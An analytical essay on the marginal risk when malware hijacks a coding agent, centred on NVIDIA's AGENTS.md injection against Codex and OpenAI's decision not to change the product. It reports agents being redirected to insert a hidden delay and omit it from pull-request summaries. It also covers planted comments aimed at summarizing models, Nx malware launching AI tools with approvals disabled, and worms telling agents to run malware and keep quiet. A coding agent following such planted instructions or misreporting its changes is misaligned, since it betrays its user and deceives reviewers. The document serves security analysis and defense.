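# Measuring marginal risk when an AI agent converts one attacker capability into another

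## What does it mean to convert one attacker capability into another?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project, runs commands and submits its changes for review. Part of what it does depends on plain text files in the project, and whoever can write to those files can steer the agent. Sometimes that is an attacker who already has a program of his own running on the machine. He starts with one attacker capability, meaning something an attacker is able to do to a system, such as run code or write a file. He ends with another: an AI agent that works for him. Using one attacker capability to obtain another, here by way of an AI agent, is a conversion. (What the AI model itself is able to do is a separate matter, and the term for it is model capability.)

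Security engineers disagree about whether a conversion like this makes anyone worse off, since the attacker already had access before the agent was involved. The central case is an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the attack, and OpenAI decided that it required no change to the product. Judging such a case requires some understanding of what an intruder on an ordinary computer can and cannot do.

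### A developer's laptop

A developer maintains an online shop's website. Her laptop holds the shop's source code, a browser logged in to her email, a key file that lets her send code to the shop's server, and her tax returns. The operating system runs each program under an account, and that account's permissions determine which files the program can read or change. Her text editor and a game she downloaded both run under her account, so in principle either could open her tax returns.

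Code execution is the ability to run programs of one's choice on someone else's machine, with the permissions of the account they run under. An attacker may be able to get it without breaking in. The shop's website, like nearly all software, depends on libraries that strangers wrote, and her laptop runs that code whenever she builds or tests the project. In a supply chain attack, one of those libraries is malicious, so the attacker's program runs with her account's permissions. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, single out the nastiest form, in which earlier versions of the library were trustworthy and a minor upgrade brings in the malicious code.

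The attacker's program can copy the key file and the tax returns, and it can alter the shop's source code. With only her permissions, it cannot read another user's files on the laptop or replace protected parts of the operating system. It also cannot put new code on the live website if the company's server requires a colleague's approval first. Each of these limits is a security boundary, a line between parts of a system that an attacker should not be able to cross.

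A system's designer partly decides where one capability ends and another begins. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* reproduces an example from OpenAI's rules for rewarding people who report flaws. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter runs Python programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Running code there earned no reward, because that is the product's purpose. Anyone who thought they had run code outside the sandbox had to attach the output of a command that identifies the operating system, so that OpenAI could tell whether they had.

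### What a coding agent reads, does and leaves behind

Suppose the developer now installs a coding agent and asks it to add a delivery option to the shop. The agent consists of an AI model, which only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in OpenAI's product. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder or running the tests. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model sends a final message, and one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

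Everything the model acts on therefore reaches it as text in one growing prompt. Each piece is labeled system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of how much weight it should have. The developer's request about delivery is labeled "user", and so is a block of standing instructions that Codex collects from several sources before she types anything.

Much of that standing guidance comes from instruction files, which are project files, such as AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads and treats as trusted. The project behind AGENTS.md describes it as a README for agents and says more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. A typical file lists the commands that install and test the software, style rules ("single quotes, no semicolons") and the preferred format for pull request titles. If the file lists tests, the agent will try to run them. Other vendors' products also read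 AGENTS.md. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for it alongside CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md.

Codex looks for these files before it does any work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it first reads a global file in the user's home directory, then goes from the top of the project down to the current folder, taking at most one file from each folder. It joins them all into one text of up to 32 kilobytes by default, in which guidance from files nearer the current folder comes later and overrides earlier guidance. Codex builds this text once per run, so a change made to a file during a run enters the standing guidance only at the next start, though the model may read the changed file sooner with a tool call. The format's maintainers intend the user's explicit request to override everything in the file, but that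 is a rule for how models should behave, and the prompt contains both as text under the same label.

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement by planting text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent run a command, and how much the command can do depends again on permissions. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that an agent running on a personal laptop without further limits has the same access as its user, including to her passwords and keys.

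OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides the limits on Codex into two layers. A sandbox limits the agent's commands, by default, to the project folder and temporary folders, with no network access. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user before acting, for instance before it edits a file outside those folders. In the cloud version, each task runs in an isolated container on OpenAI's computers. The setup phase can use the network to install libraries and can read any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline unless the user has allowed network access.

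The default sandbox also makes .git, .agents and .codex read-only inside the project folder, but not AGENTS.md. This omission may not matter much here, because the sandbox restricts only the commands that the agent runs. A malicious library that the developer runs from her own terminal is outside the sandbox and can write to any of these files.

When the agent finishes, it leaves several traces of its work, mainly the changed files. On a shared project, it usually submits these as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine and accept. The pull request includes a title, a summary, a diff that lists the changes line by line, and one or more commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved change. The user also gets a closing message, such as "I've added the delivery option". Logs may record the agent's tool calls, the approvals and the instruction files it loaded,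 but Codex exports its detailed activity records only if someone turns that on.

These traces are produced in different ways. Version-control software computes the diff by comparing files, regardless of what the model says about the change. The model writes the summary, the commit message and the closing message, and no step in the loop that Bolin describes compares the closing message with the commands that came before it. A log falls between these two kinds of trace because ordinary software writes it, but a program running as the developer could alter it if it is stored on the laptop.

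Two more terms describe what an attacker may do. Goal redirection is making an agent pursue the attacker's task instead of or as well as the user's. A falsified record is a summary, log, commit message or approval prompt that misstates what an agent did or is about to do. If the altered AGENTS.md in the shop project leads the agent to remove the check on discount codes while it adds the delivery option, that is goal redirection. If the summary then mentions only the delivery option, it is a falsified record. Either can happen without the other, since a redirected agent may report its work accurately, in which case a colleague who reads the summary will catch the change. One instruction file may also affect both the work and its review, since the AGENTS.md that guides Codex when it writes code can now guide it when it reviews code too (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*).

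### Two directions of conversion

Conversion can run from planted text to code execution, or from code execution to control of the agent.

An attacker who starts from text controls only words, for example on a web page or in a project he has put online. Microsoft (2026) found two critical flaws that such an attacker could exploit in Semantic Kernel, its own toolkit for building agents. With one of them, a single prompt was enough to start a program on the computer that hosted the agent. Microsoft fixed both flaws, and its researchers blamed the tools. The model had turned language into tool calls, as intended, and the surrounding software had trusted the result. The researchers advised treating anything the model can influence as though the attacker had typed it.

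OpenAI has accepted a conversion in this direction as a vulnerability in Codex. OpenAI's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how it works. A user opens a project that an attacker has prepared, and Codex follows the instructions in it. Because of a parsing error, Codex treats a command that writes a file as safe and runs it without asking the user. If the sandbox permits the write, the command changes Codex's configuration. When Codex later loads that configuration, it starts a server chosen by the attacker, which runs code with the user's privileges. OpenAI repaired the fault, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored it 8.8 out of 10. Nine days after that entry appeared, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) disclosed another way to attack Codex,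 in which a malicious page or file could lead to code execution as the current user. OpenAI issued an update for that as well.

An attacker who starts with code execution has a simpler job. His program is already on the machine, so it can write the text he wants into the agent's instruction file or settings, which the agent reads every time it starts.

Security teams commonly accept the conversion from text to code execution as a vulnerability, because it lets an outsider who could only write text cross a boundary that should have stopped him. They dispute the conversion from code execution to control of the agent, because the attacker had already crossed that boundary and could apparently have done the same damage without the agent.

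This reasoning predates AI agents. The Chromium project, which develops the browser that Google Chrome is built on, does not count it as a security bug if malicious software already running outside the browser loads a harmful extension into it. Such an attack is outside its threat model, the description of which attackers a system should withstand. OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, has a similar rule, under which anyone who can modify its configuration on the host machine counts as a trusted operator. But the project did treat it as a vulnerability when a prompt-injected model could change protected settings, including the sandbox policy. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* records the fix and lists the severity as medium. OpenClaw thus treats a write to the agent's configuration as a flaw if the attacker could previously only supply text to the model, but not if they already had access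 to the host.

Vendors do not accept every report that starts from planted files, either. Adversa AI, a security company, reported a way for a prepared project to run code through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that the user had consented to the project's whole configuration by clicking "Yes, I trust this folder". Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a vendor statement that extends this consent to material that arrives later, such as a malicious pull request to a project the user has already trusted. Triage is the work of deciding whether a reported problem is a vulnerability, how serious it is and whether to fix it. The direction of a conversion is only a rough guide to how triage will go, and the location of the boundary matters more.

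Vendors may also take an interest in agent hijacking that doesn't lead to code execution. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a separate reward programme for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts cases in which an attacker's text makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products the programme covers. Control of the agent is evidently useful to an attacker who previously had only text, but it is harder to say whether it is useful to one who could already run code.

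### Baseline, marginal risk and uplift

Suppose a burglar who is already in a house finds the car keys on a hook in the hall. How much does keeping the keys there add to the harm he can do?

The baseline is what the attacker could do anyway. A burglar in the house without the keys, for example, can still carry off the television and the jewellery. Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms, each the size of a loss weighted by its likelihood. The marginal risk of leaving the keys on the hook is the expected loss with them there minus the expected loss from the same burglar in the same house if the owner had kept them in her pocket. For a coding agent, it is the expected harm with the AI system present minus the expected harm at the baseline.

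The marginal risk of leaving car keys on a hook in the house is the difference they make to a burglar who is already inside. If the car is so old that a screwdriver will start it, the keys add little to what he can take, though they may save him five minutes and a good deal of noise. If the car won't start without its key, the keys let him take a car he otherwise couldn't. The corresponding term for AI is uplift, which means the improvement in an attacker's chance of success, speed, cost or scale that comes from an AI system. Anyone who assumes that a house is already lost once a burglar is inside will put the marginal risk at zero for both cars, which is badly wrong for the newer one. Comparing with a house that has no burglar makes the opposite mistake, because it attributes to the keys even the loss of the television, which he could have taken without them.

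The argument against counting the conversion from code execution to control of the agent has the same form. If code execution already permits everything, the conversion adds nothing, however alarming the demonstration looks. The argument is valid, so the dispute has to be about its premise that code execution permits everything.

The premise looks strong on the shop developer's laptop, where the malicious library runs with her full permissions and the agent, in its default sandbox, has fewer. The library could have removed the discount check without an AI model, though its author had never seen the code base and might have needed some work to do it neatly. The comparison is less obvious in a cloud container. The attacker's program is isolated there, usually with no network connection once the agent has started, but the agent's changes leave the container as a pull request, with a summary,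 for a colleague to read and perhaps approve.

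## What did NVIDIA report about Codex, and why did OpenAI decline to change it?

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI products to find their weaknesses, tested the cloud version of Codex on a small project. The whole project was a Go program of about ten lines that printed "Hello, World!". The program first passed the greeting through echo, a malicious library the red team had written.

### The test

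NVIDIA ran the test with the agent's internet access turned off. The container had a single set-up command, `go mod tidy`, which downloads the libraries a Go project needs. The red team, acting as the developer, asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex began the task in a new isolated environment.

The echo library looks harmless because it returns whatever text it is given. But it first checks for an environment variable (a named setting that running programs can read) that is present in Codex's containers. If it finds the variable, echo writes an AGENTS.md file into the folder where the program is running, replacing any file of that name. Otherwise it only returns the text, so a developer who tries the library on her own laptop will notice nothing odd.

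The planted instructions required the agent to add a five-minute pause to the start of any Go program in the project. The agent was not to mention the pause in anything it wrote about its work, and had to describe the pull request in the words of the developer's original request. The red team also wrote that these instructions outranked the developer's and that the agent should skip the work she had asked for.

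Codex complied. The program that NVIDIA published afterwards starts with the pause and still prints "Hello, World!". Above the pause, the agent wrote a comment, which has no effect when the program runs, asking any AI model that might summarize the change to leave the pause out. The pull request summary did leave it out, and NVIDIA attributes this to the comment. The attack therefore contained two prompt injections. The instruction file redirected the agent that wrote the code, and the agent's comment then influenced the model that wrote the summary. The outcome was both goal redirection and a falsified record.

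### When the library's code ran

Accounts differ on when the attacker's code ran. NVIDIA's text puts it at the build step, when Go turns source code into a runnable program. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, a guide to defending Codex against this attack, puts it earlier, at `go mod tidy`.

The code that NVIDIA published fits neither account. The line that writes the file is inside the function that returns the text, so it runs only when a program calls that function. Valsorda (2022), in *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks*, explains that Go's developers deliberately ensured that neither downloading nor building a library runs any of its code. Many other languages let a library run code as soon as it is installed. NVIDIA printed only part of echo, and code in the rest could have run slightly sooner, but still only after the program had started. So something ran the greeting program after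 set-up, most likely Codex itself, checking its work, though NVIDIA does not say.

If Codex did start the program, the planted file appeared after the agent had begun work. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex loads its instruction files only at the start of a run, so the agent would have had to come across the file on its own, for instance while listing the folder or checking which files had changed. NVIDIA's statement that the agent "detects" the file is compatible with this. Alternatively, Codex may have handled these files differently in July 2025.

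The guide also warns that a planted file will hijack every later session in the project. That could happen on a laptop, where the file stays until someone removes it. It is less likely in the set-up NVIDIA tested, where each task starts in a fresh environment and the file would have to enter the shared project to survive.

### Seven weeks of correspondence

The red team sent OpenAI a technical report and a working example on 1 July 2025. OpenAI replied on 24 July, asking how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised library and whether the change would be visible in the diff.

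NVIDIA answered each point on 28 July. It argued first that AI-assisted attacks can adapt, because an agent can read a project the attacker has never seen and fit the malicious change to it, whereas a fixed piece of malicious code makes the same change everywhere. It also argued that manual review of diffs has limits. The report then went through OpenAI's internal channels, and on 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk. It planned no changes. NVIDIA published its account eight months later, on 20 April 2026, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*.

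NVIDIA paraphrases OpenAI's decision in one sentence and does not reproduce the letters. According to that paraphrase, the attack adds little "beyond what is already achievable through compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs". A dependency is a library that a project relies on. An inference API is a service that lets any program send text to an AI model and receive its reply.

The sentence contains two baselines that need different arguments: malicious code alone, and malicious code that calls a model itself through an inference API, without touching the developer's agent. OpenAI's July question included only traditional dependency compromise as a baseline, so OpenAI may have added the second one in response to NVIDIA's point about adaptability. The sentence leaves out the diff, although OpenAI had asked about that too.

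### Malicious code alone

Against this baseline, OpenAI's case is very strong for the attack NVIDIA demonstrated. The echo library could have opened the program's source file and inserted the pause itself, since finding the start of a Go program and adding a fixed line takes no intelligence. It could also have inserted the comment for the summarizing model.

The attacker could have slowed the program even more easily by making the library wait five minutes before returning the text, since the greeting program calls echo every time it runs. The program would have been just as slow, and the project's own source code would have shown no trace of the cause. By going through the agent, the red team put the sabotage in a diff where a colleague might see it. For this harm, the conversion added nothing and probably made the attack easier to catch.

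NVIDIA suggests that attackers could use the same route to run code in GitHub workflows, particularly in the automated checks that run while a pull request is under review. The malicious library weakens this example too, because checks that run the changed program will usually run the library as well. The attacker's code would then run in the workflow without any help from Codex.

Some harms depend on understanding the project. The library's author can write a rule that inserts a pause anywhere, but he can't write one that quietly weakens the discount check in a shop whose code he has never read. To do that from inside the library, he needs something that can read the shop's code.

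### Malicious code that calls a model itself

The inference APIs OpenAI mentioned would meet that need. The library could send the shop's source code to a commercial model, ask for a suitable change and write the result into the files. If it can do this, the developer's own agent adds little adaptability, because the attacker already has an equivalent. The attacker would need an account with a model provider or a model on his own server, and the model would have to carry out the request. A capable attacker could meet these requirements without great difficulty.

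The attacker would also need a network connection, which the library in NVIDIA's test probably didn't have. The red team had left the agent offline, which is OpenAI's default for cloud tasks, and the library's code could run only when the greeting program ran. If Codex ran the program while working, the library could not have called an outside model, so the attacker could use only the model already working on the project.

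So the second baseline, taken literally, was probably unavailable to an attacker in the case OpenAI was judging. But an attacker could get around this in several ways. In a language that runs a library's code on download, the malicious code would run during set-up, while the network is available and the user's configured secrets are still in the container. The library could also act on the developer's laptop, which is normally online, instead of doing nothing there, as echo did. And if the project is public, the attacker can study it in advance with any model and put the finished change in the library.

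The case that the conversion adds risk is therefore strongest when the project is private and the attacker's code runs only where it cannot reach a network. This claim is narrower than NVIDIA's post might suggest, but OpenAI's sentence does not address it. The red team's test does not establish it either, because the agent made a change that required no adaptation.

### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA does not contest the decision and calls OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment". It gives the same reason OpenAI had raised in July, that the attack requires a malicious library, which would already give the attacker code execution. Yet in the same post, NVIDIA describes the finding as a Codex vulnerability and argues that it reveals a new dimension of supply chain risk.

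OpenAI's and NVIDIA's views are compatible if they address different questions. OpenAI had to decide whether Codex needed repair. NVIDIA was telling companies that use coding agents what a compromised library can now affect. Such a library could already deliver harmful code directly. Now it can also change what the agent does and, through the agent, the description that colleagues read. NVIDIA thinks the industry should consider this as agents spread, but it doesn't estimate how much the risk rises.

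NVIDIA's advice is also for users. It recommends alerts for unexpected file changes, integrity controls on AGENTS.md, and security agents that audit AI-written pull requests, along with two of its own products, a scanner called garak and a filter called NeMo Guardrails.

Another item on the list, fixing the exact version of each library, would help less in this case than it seems. Valsorda explains that Go already records the version of every library a project uses, so a new malicious release affects nobody until someone deliberately updates. Only two commands can change that record. NVIDIA's environment ran one of them, `go mod tidy`, as its set-up script, although Go's developers do not expect anyone to run it automatically. Fixing a version also gives no protection if that version was malicious from the start, as echo was.

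### What one demonstration can support

The test shows that the attack is possible, because it succeeded at least once. Codex followed instructions in a file that a library had planted, abandoned the developer's request and produced a pull request whose summary omitted the only change to the program's behaviour. Backslash Security describes a similar weakness in the version of Codex that runs on a developer's computer and classifies it as a missing trust boundary.

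NVIDIA does not report how many times it tried the attack, how often it succeeded, or which model it used, so the attack's success rate is unknown. An attack that succeeds nine times in ten poses a greater risk than one that succeeds once in fifty, particularly if failed attempts leave a strange instruction file for the developer to find. The test also dates from 2025. Codex releases in autumn 2026 offered GPT-6.1 models, and the test cannot show whether those would follow the instructions in the same file.

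The test also had no comparison case. The obvious one would have the same library write the pause and the comment straight into the same project's source code, without any instruction file. If the summary had still omitted the pause, control of the coding agent would have contributed nothing to the concealment. If the summary had mentioned it, there would be some evidence that the conversion mattered. Without that comparison, the demonstration measures the whole attack, including what the attacker could have done anyway.

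NVIDIA also reports no test of human reviewers. Its statement that the delay "goes unnoticed" is based on the summary. A colleague who opened the diff would see a five-minute pause that nobody had requested, directly below a comment asking AI models not to mention it. She might also notice that the greeting, which the task was meant to change, was still the same. If the summary followed the planted instructions and repeated the developer's request, it described a change that was not in the code.

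These signs would be hard to miss in a program of this size, but might be easier to miss among several hundred changed lines. A more careful attacker would also have let the agent do the requested work. NVIDIA presumably had such cases in mind when it mentioned the limitations of manual diff review. It is reasonable to expect that reviewers would miss more in those cases, but the red team did not test this.

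### Codex since the decision

OpenAI has changed several of Codex's protections since August 2025, but its documentation and release notes up to mid-November 2026 still list no default write protection for AGENTS.md. In *feat*, the code change that extended read-only protection from .git to .codex, Codex's developers explained why the default sandbox protects these folders. A file in .codex can switch off the sandbox, so anyone who altered it could give the agent full privileges the next time it ran. A script in .git can run with the user's own privileges when she next saves a change to the project's history. The developers wrote automated tests to check that the sandbox blocks attempts to plant either kind of file, and that a command can still write an ordinary file in the project's main folder, where AGENTS.md usually is.

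The criterion was therefore whether a file could expand the agent's permissions. An altered AGENTS.md changes what the agent tries to do with the permissions it already has. Leaving it writable is consistent with OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA, though the developers did not discuss instruction files in that change.

Users can now add the protection themselves. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a feature, still in beta in July 2026, that lets users make chosen files read-only for commands that Codex runs on their machines. If a user made AGENTS.md read-only and Codex ran a program containing a library like echo, the sandbox should block the write, but it would not cover a program that the user ran from their own terminal. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* recommends such a rule and adds that Codex, as of version 0.128.0, did not check where an instruction file came from.

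Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes a more recent change, in version 0.169.0 from 13 November. Codex's command for unattended runs now keeps a project's configuration disabled in folders that the user has not marked as trusted, even when the agent has permission to write there. The release note does not mention AGENTS.md, and the change would do little against a malicious library in a project that the developer already trusts.

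OpenAI's strongest warning about AGENTS.md files is in *Security*, its guidance for running Codex automatically on GitHub. It says that when Codex works on the contents of a pull request, any AGENTS.md file among them is untrusted input. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists documentation of this kind among OpenAI's responses to an attack that researchers presented in August. The warning covers outsiders who can submit text for review, but not a malicious library already running inside the project, as in NVIDIA's report.

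## What can the attacker do through the agent that code execution alone did not allow?

OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA mentioned two kinds of attack that don't involve the developer's agent. The attacker can rely on a malicious library alone, or have the library call an AI model. To compare these with the attack NVIDIA demonstrated, suppose three attackers have each slipped a malicious library into the online shop's project. The first wrote a fixed script, which does the same thing on every machine it reaches. The second wrote malware that sends text to an AI model he chose and runs the code it returns. The third, a hijacker, takes over the coding agent the developer already uses, either by changing the files it reads or by starting it with his own request.

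The attacker who hijacks the developer's agent, the one whose malware calls an outside model, and the one who runs a script all have code execution with the same permissions, so the conversion adds only what the hijacker can do and the other two can't. The hijacker also needs the developer to have a working agent whose model will comply with the request. The malware needs a network connection and a model that will comply, while the script needs only code execution.

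### Adapting to each project

A script can only look for what its author expected to find. In August 2025 an attacker tried to get around this limit by using his victims' own AI tools. He used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes what these versions did. A conventional script collected access tokens (strings of characters that let a program log in to a service) and other secrets, and posted them publicly on GitHub from the victim's own account. The malware also checked for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started any it found with the approval prompts turned off, and asked for a list of files that might be worth stealing.

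More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and Wiz, a security company, obtained the leaked data for over a thousand of them. About half the victims had at least one of the AI tools, though some had no credit or no valid login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its searches failed because it was confined by default to the current project folder. In many other cases the agent searched only the folder containing Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI part of the attack sent out data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

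The attack leaked over 2,000 working secrets, but Wiz found fewer than 100 in the roughly 20,000 files that the AI tools had picked out. The script had already taken the secrets in the obvious places, which left the agents with the harder job. Anything they found that the script had missed was a gain, but a small one, and it probably did not require a model. The attacker's first request was largely a list of file names and folders to search, and an ordinary script can do that search with no risk of refusal. Wiz suggests that AI gave the attacker flexibility and perhaps a way past security software, but also added many more ways to fail. The attacker reworded the request twice during the attack, and one of the new versions led to refusals.

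These figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would obey instructions like NVIDIA's. A request to search someone's whole computer for interesting files looks suspicious, whereas a small change to a program looks like the agent's normal work. The models are also more than a year old. The Nx attacker never asked the agents to change any code, so the attack did not test NVIDIA's claim that an agent can fit a malicious change to a project the attacker has never seen.

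Other attackers have built malware with its own access to a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, through the hosting service Hugging Face, and ran them without checking them. Google's researchers had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents from the usual folders, tasks a script could also have done.

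The other examples were less mature. PROMPTFLUX contained a function that used Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but its developer had disabled that function in the samples Google examined. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, which obtained code from Gemini to download and run further malware. Google had not linked it to any attack campaign.

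So the known cases show that malware can call a model, but there is little sign that it used the model for anything that required one. Malware that calls a model would still work on the shop developer's laptop, which is online, so hijacking her agent makes the attacker only slightly more adaptable there. But the hijacked agent has the developer's request in its prompt, so it can hide the change in work she is expecting. The hijacker's requests also arrive through a paying customer's account. Google could disable the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, but a provider that finds a hijacked agent cannot simply close the victim's account. An attacker who runs an open model on his own server also avoids being cut off by a provider.

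### Reach beyond the sandbox

Whether malware in Codex's cloud container can call an outside model depends on when it runs. Set-up scripts have full internet access, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, so a malicious library that runs during set-up can get a tailored change from that model before Codex starts work. A library that first runs while the agent is working, as in NVIDIA's test, has no internet access by default.

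The sandbox on a developer's own machine is also offline by default. When a user allows some network access, OpenAI applies the rules about permitted destinations to every program that the agent's commands start. So a malicious library that activates during a test run is subject to the same rules as the command that started the tests.

Hijacking the agent gives an attacker confined to an offline sandbox the use of a capable model, which code execution alone did not provide. The restrictions on commands do not cut the agent's connection to its own model, so an offline library can get text to that model by writing it into a file that the agent reads. The library has hardly any other way to get such help. Its author could pack a small model into the library, but that model would be much weaker and would make the download conspicuously large.

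Hijacking the agent helps the attacker much less with getting data out. With the network off, neither the agent nor the library can send the shop's source code to the attacker. The agent's changes leave the container as a pull request, but a script can edit the same files, and its edits will normally appear in the diff too. Hijacking the agent could still help keep those edits in the pull request, because the agent might otherwise notice that it didn't make them and undo or mention them.

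Many users will choose partial internet access. OpenAI advises them to allow only the domains and types of request that the work needs. The Nx attack is a good argument for restricting the type of request, because it sent the stolen secrets out through GitHub, a domain most developers would allow. Once such a site is open for uploads, a script can use it as easily as an agent can.

Connected services are a clearer case of added reach. A shop may connect its agent to its customer support system so that the agent can read bug reports. A program confined to the project folder cannot open that system, but a hijacked agent can. OpenAI requires approval for calls that a connected tool labels as destructive, so this safeguard relies on accurate labels. Reading customers' complaints would presumably not count as destructive.

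On the laptop, a library that the developer runs from her own terminal can access more than her sandboxed agent can. The same was true in the Nx attack, where the malware could read the victim's home folder, but Gemini's folder restriction prevented the agent that the malware started from doing so.

### Borrowed identity and credentials

A coding agent often acts in its user's name. It may send code to GitHub from her account or log in to a server with her key. On an unprotected laptop, the attacker can do these things without the agent. In *Postmortem*, Hsu describes a separate incident in which a contributor to the Nx project installed a malicious package on 11 May 2026. Within 74 seconds of starting, the malware had obtained and used the contributor's GitHub token. Hsu lists three ways it could have obtained the token. None involves an AI agent, and any program running under the contributor's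 account could use them. A week later, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, the project's extension for code editors, under the contributor's name.

An attacker can even make commits under the agent's name without using the agent. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* describes a worm that appeared on the same day in May and spread by itself from one software package to others. The traces it left included unauthorised commits whose author address began with "claude". Anyone making a commit can enter any author they like, so a coding agent's name there does not prove that the agent made the change.

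The agent gives the attacker more when the attacker's program can't read the credential. Hsu recommends a secret manager that supplies the GitHub token only to the command that needs it, which leaves no copy on the disk to steal. If the developer starts her agent with a token supplied this way, a hijacked agent may be able to use it until the session ends. Malware elsewhere on the laptop would have to capture the token while it is in use, which is harder, though not impossible for a program with her permissions.

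Some actions require a second person. When the attacker published the Nx Console extension, any core contributor could release a new version alone. The project now requires two administrators to approve each release. Neither a stolen token nor a hijacked agent can supply that approval, although a misleading description of the change might help the attacker obtain it.

### After the malicious package is gone

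Suppose an attacker wants the shop's website to pause for five minutes whenever it starts. His malicious library can do this without the agent from the first day. On the tenth day someone exposes the library, and the developer removes it, which also ends the pause.

If the attacker had put the pause in the shop's own source code, the site would have kept pausing after the library was removed, until someone found the line responsible. Editing the source therefore gains him only the pauses that occur after the first ten days.

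But the hijacked agent accounts for little of this gain. The library could have inserted the line itself on the first day, and the line would have lasted just as long, because that depends on where it is, not who wrote it. The agent adds persistence only if the script's edit would have failed or been noticed. That is unlikely when the edit inserts a fixed pause, but a script written to weaken the discount check in code its author has never seen will probably break something and lead the developer to the edit.

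Editing the source also avoids the checks that companies apply to libraries, such as scanning them for malicious code or refusing any version released within the past few days. The contributor in Hsu's account was working on a project with a seven-day wait, but an outdated version of the installation tool silently ignored that setting for a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. Even a working wait would not block a line added to the shop's own code, because the wait applies only to packages being installed.

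The edit must instead get past the people and tools that check the shop's own changes. Using the agent leaves the attacker worse off with the pause, because scanners might well overlook a delay in a library, while a colleague would probably ask about one in the diff. It may help with the discount check, since a plausible edit is harder to spot and the library would not have to contain it. The library would still need code to write the instruction file, and a scanner could look for that code.

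If other companies build on the shop's code, the attacker also benefits because the edit reaches them in an ordinary release from a maintainer they trust. This doesn't require an agent either. In the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, the attacker took over the project's publishing process, and according to Hsu, the malicious versions carried valid proof of origin.

TanStack was one of the first victims of the May 2026 worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which according to Expel compromised over 170 packages. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that the worm copied itself into folders belonging to Claude Code and the VS Code editor, and that uninstalling the package left those copies in place. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that when a developer opened an affected project in Claude Code, a program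 collected her credentials without showing anything in the terminal. The program ran again if she switched to another affected project.

Dataminr, a threat-intelligence company, reports that a later variant, Miasma, reached Microsoft's GitHub organisations on 5 June, and that GitHub disabled 73 repositories there. Four days later someone published what appeared to be the worm's source code.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes two techniques that these worms used. For tools such as Claude Code, the worm added a start-up command to the settings file. The tool's ordinary software runs such commands at the start of every session, without a model deciding whether to obey. For tools that read written instructions, such as the Cursor editor and GitHub Copilot, the worm planted text telling the model to run the malware and keep quiet about it. This is goal redirection,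 as in NVIDIA's test. Tenable gives no figure for how often the models complied. The worms' spread is not evidence that the planted text worked, because the start-up command doesn't depend on the model.

Malware already has many ways to restart itself. For example, the malicious Nx Console extension registered a backdoor with macOS so that it would run again after a reboot. A start-up command in an agent's settings adds another way, in a place where few people look. Tenable notes that few companies monitor these settings files, and that developers seldom review changes to them as they would review code. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports a similar view from Google about Dustmaker, malware from the criminal group TeamPCP. Google says the malware's files in the hidden folders of coding assistants blend in with a developer's normal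 clutter. The advantage of hiding there should shrink as security teams learn to check the folders.

Settings stored inside a project give the attacker a second advantage, because a colleague who downloads the project also receives the start-up command. The command may then run on her machine, where the attacker had no foothold before. Build scripts and editor settings can already spread malware in the same way, so the agent adds one more route to several existing ones.

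*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also directly tested persistence through configuration files, using nine combinations of coding agent and editor. The attacker has no code execution and can only publish text online. When a developer asks her agent to configure something, the agent consults the attacker's page and copies a harmful command into a configuration file. The command runs later, for example when she builds the project. The attack planted a command in all nine combinations, and the attacker could choose any command with every agent except Cursor.

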